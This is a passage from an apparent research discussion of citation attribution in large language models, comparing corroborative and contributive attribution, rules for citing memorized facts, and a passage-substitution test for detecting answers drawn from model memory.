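The main reply is that a reader who only wants to verify a claim needs a source that supports it, not an account of how the model produced it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) uses "corroborative" attribution for identifying sources that support a claim and "contributive" attribution for identifying sources the model relied on, and argues that many applications need both.

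The two aims lead to different rules when a passage confirms a fact the model has already memorized. Wallat and colleagues would have the model leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source. Xu and colleagues likewise think statements based only on memory cannot be cited. Buchmann and Gurevych want the model to cite the passage anyway, so the reader can check the fact.

Buchmann and Gurevych's rule is better for readers who open the sources. If the model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany and a passage confirms it, removing the citation only makes the claim harder to check. A "model memory" label would help readers who judge an answer by its sources without opening them, but it would have to be accurate. The best signal Abbas and colleagues found compares the model's predictions with and without the passages, but at most 45% of the claims they flagged with it came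 from memory.

A builder can still measure the problem for a whole system by changing a number in the passages and titles and asking each question again. This substitution test needs no access to the model's weights. If the model often gives the old number with a citation, users who rely on the sources' reputation need a warning.
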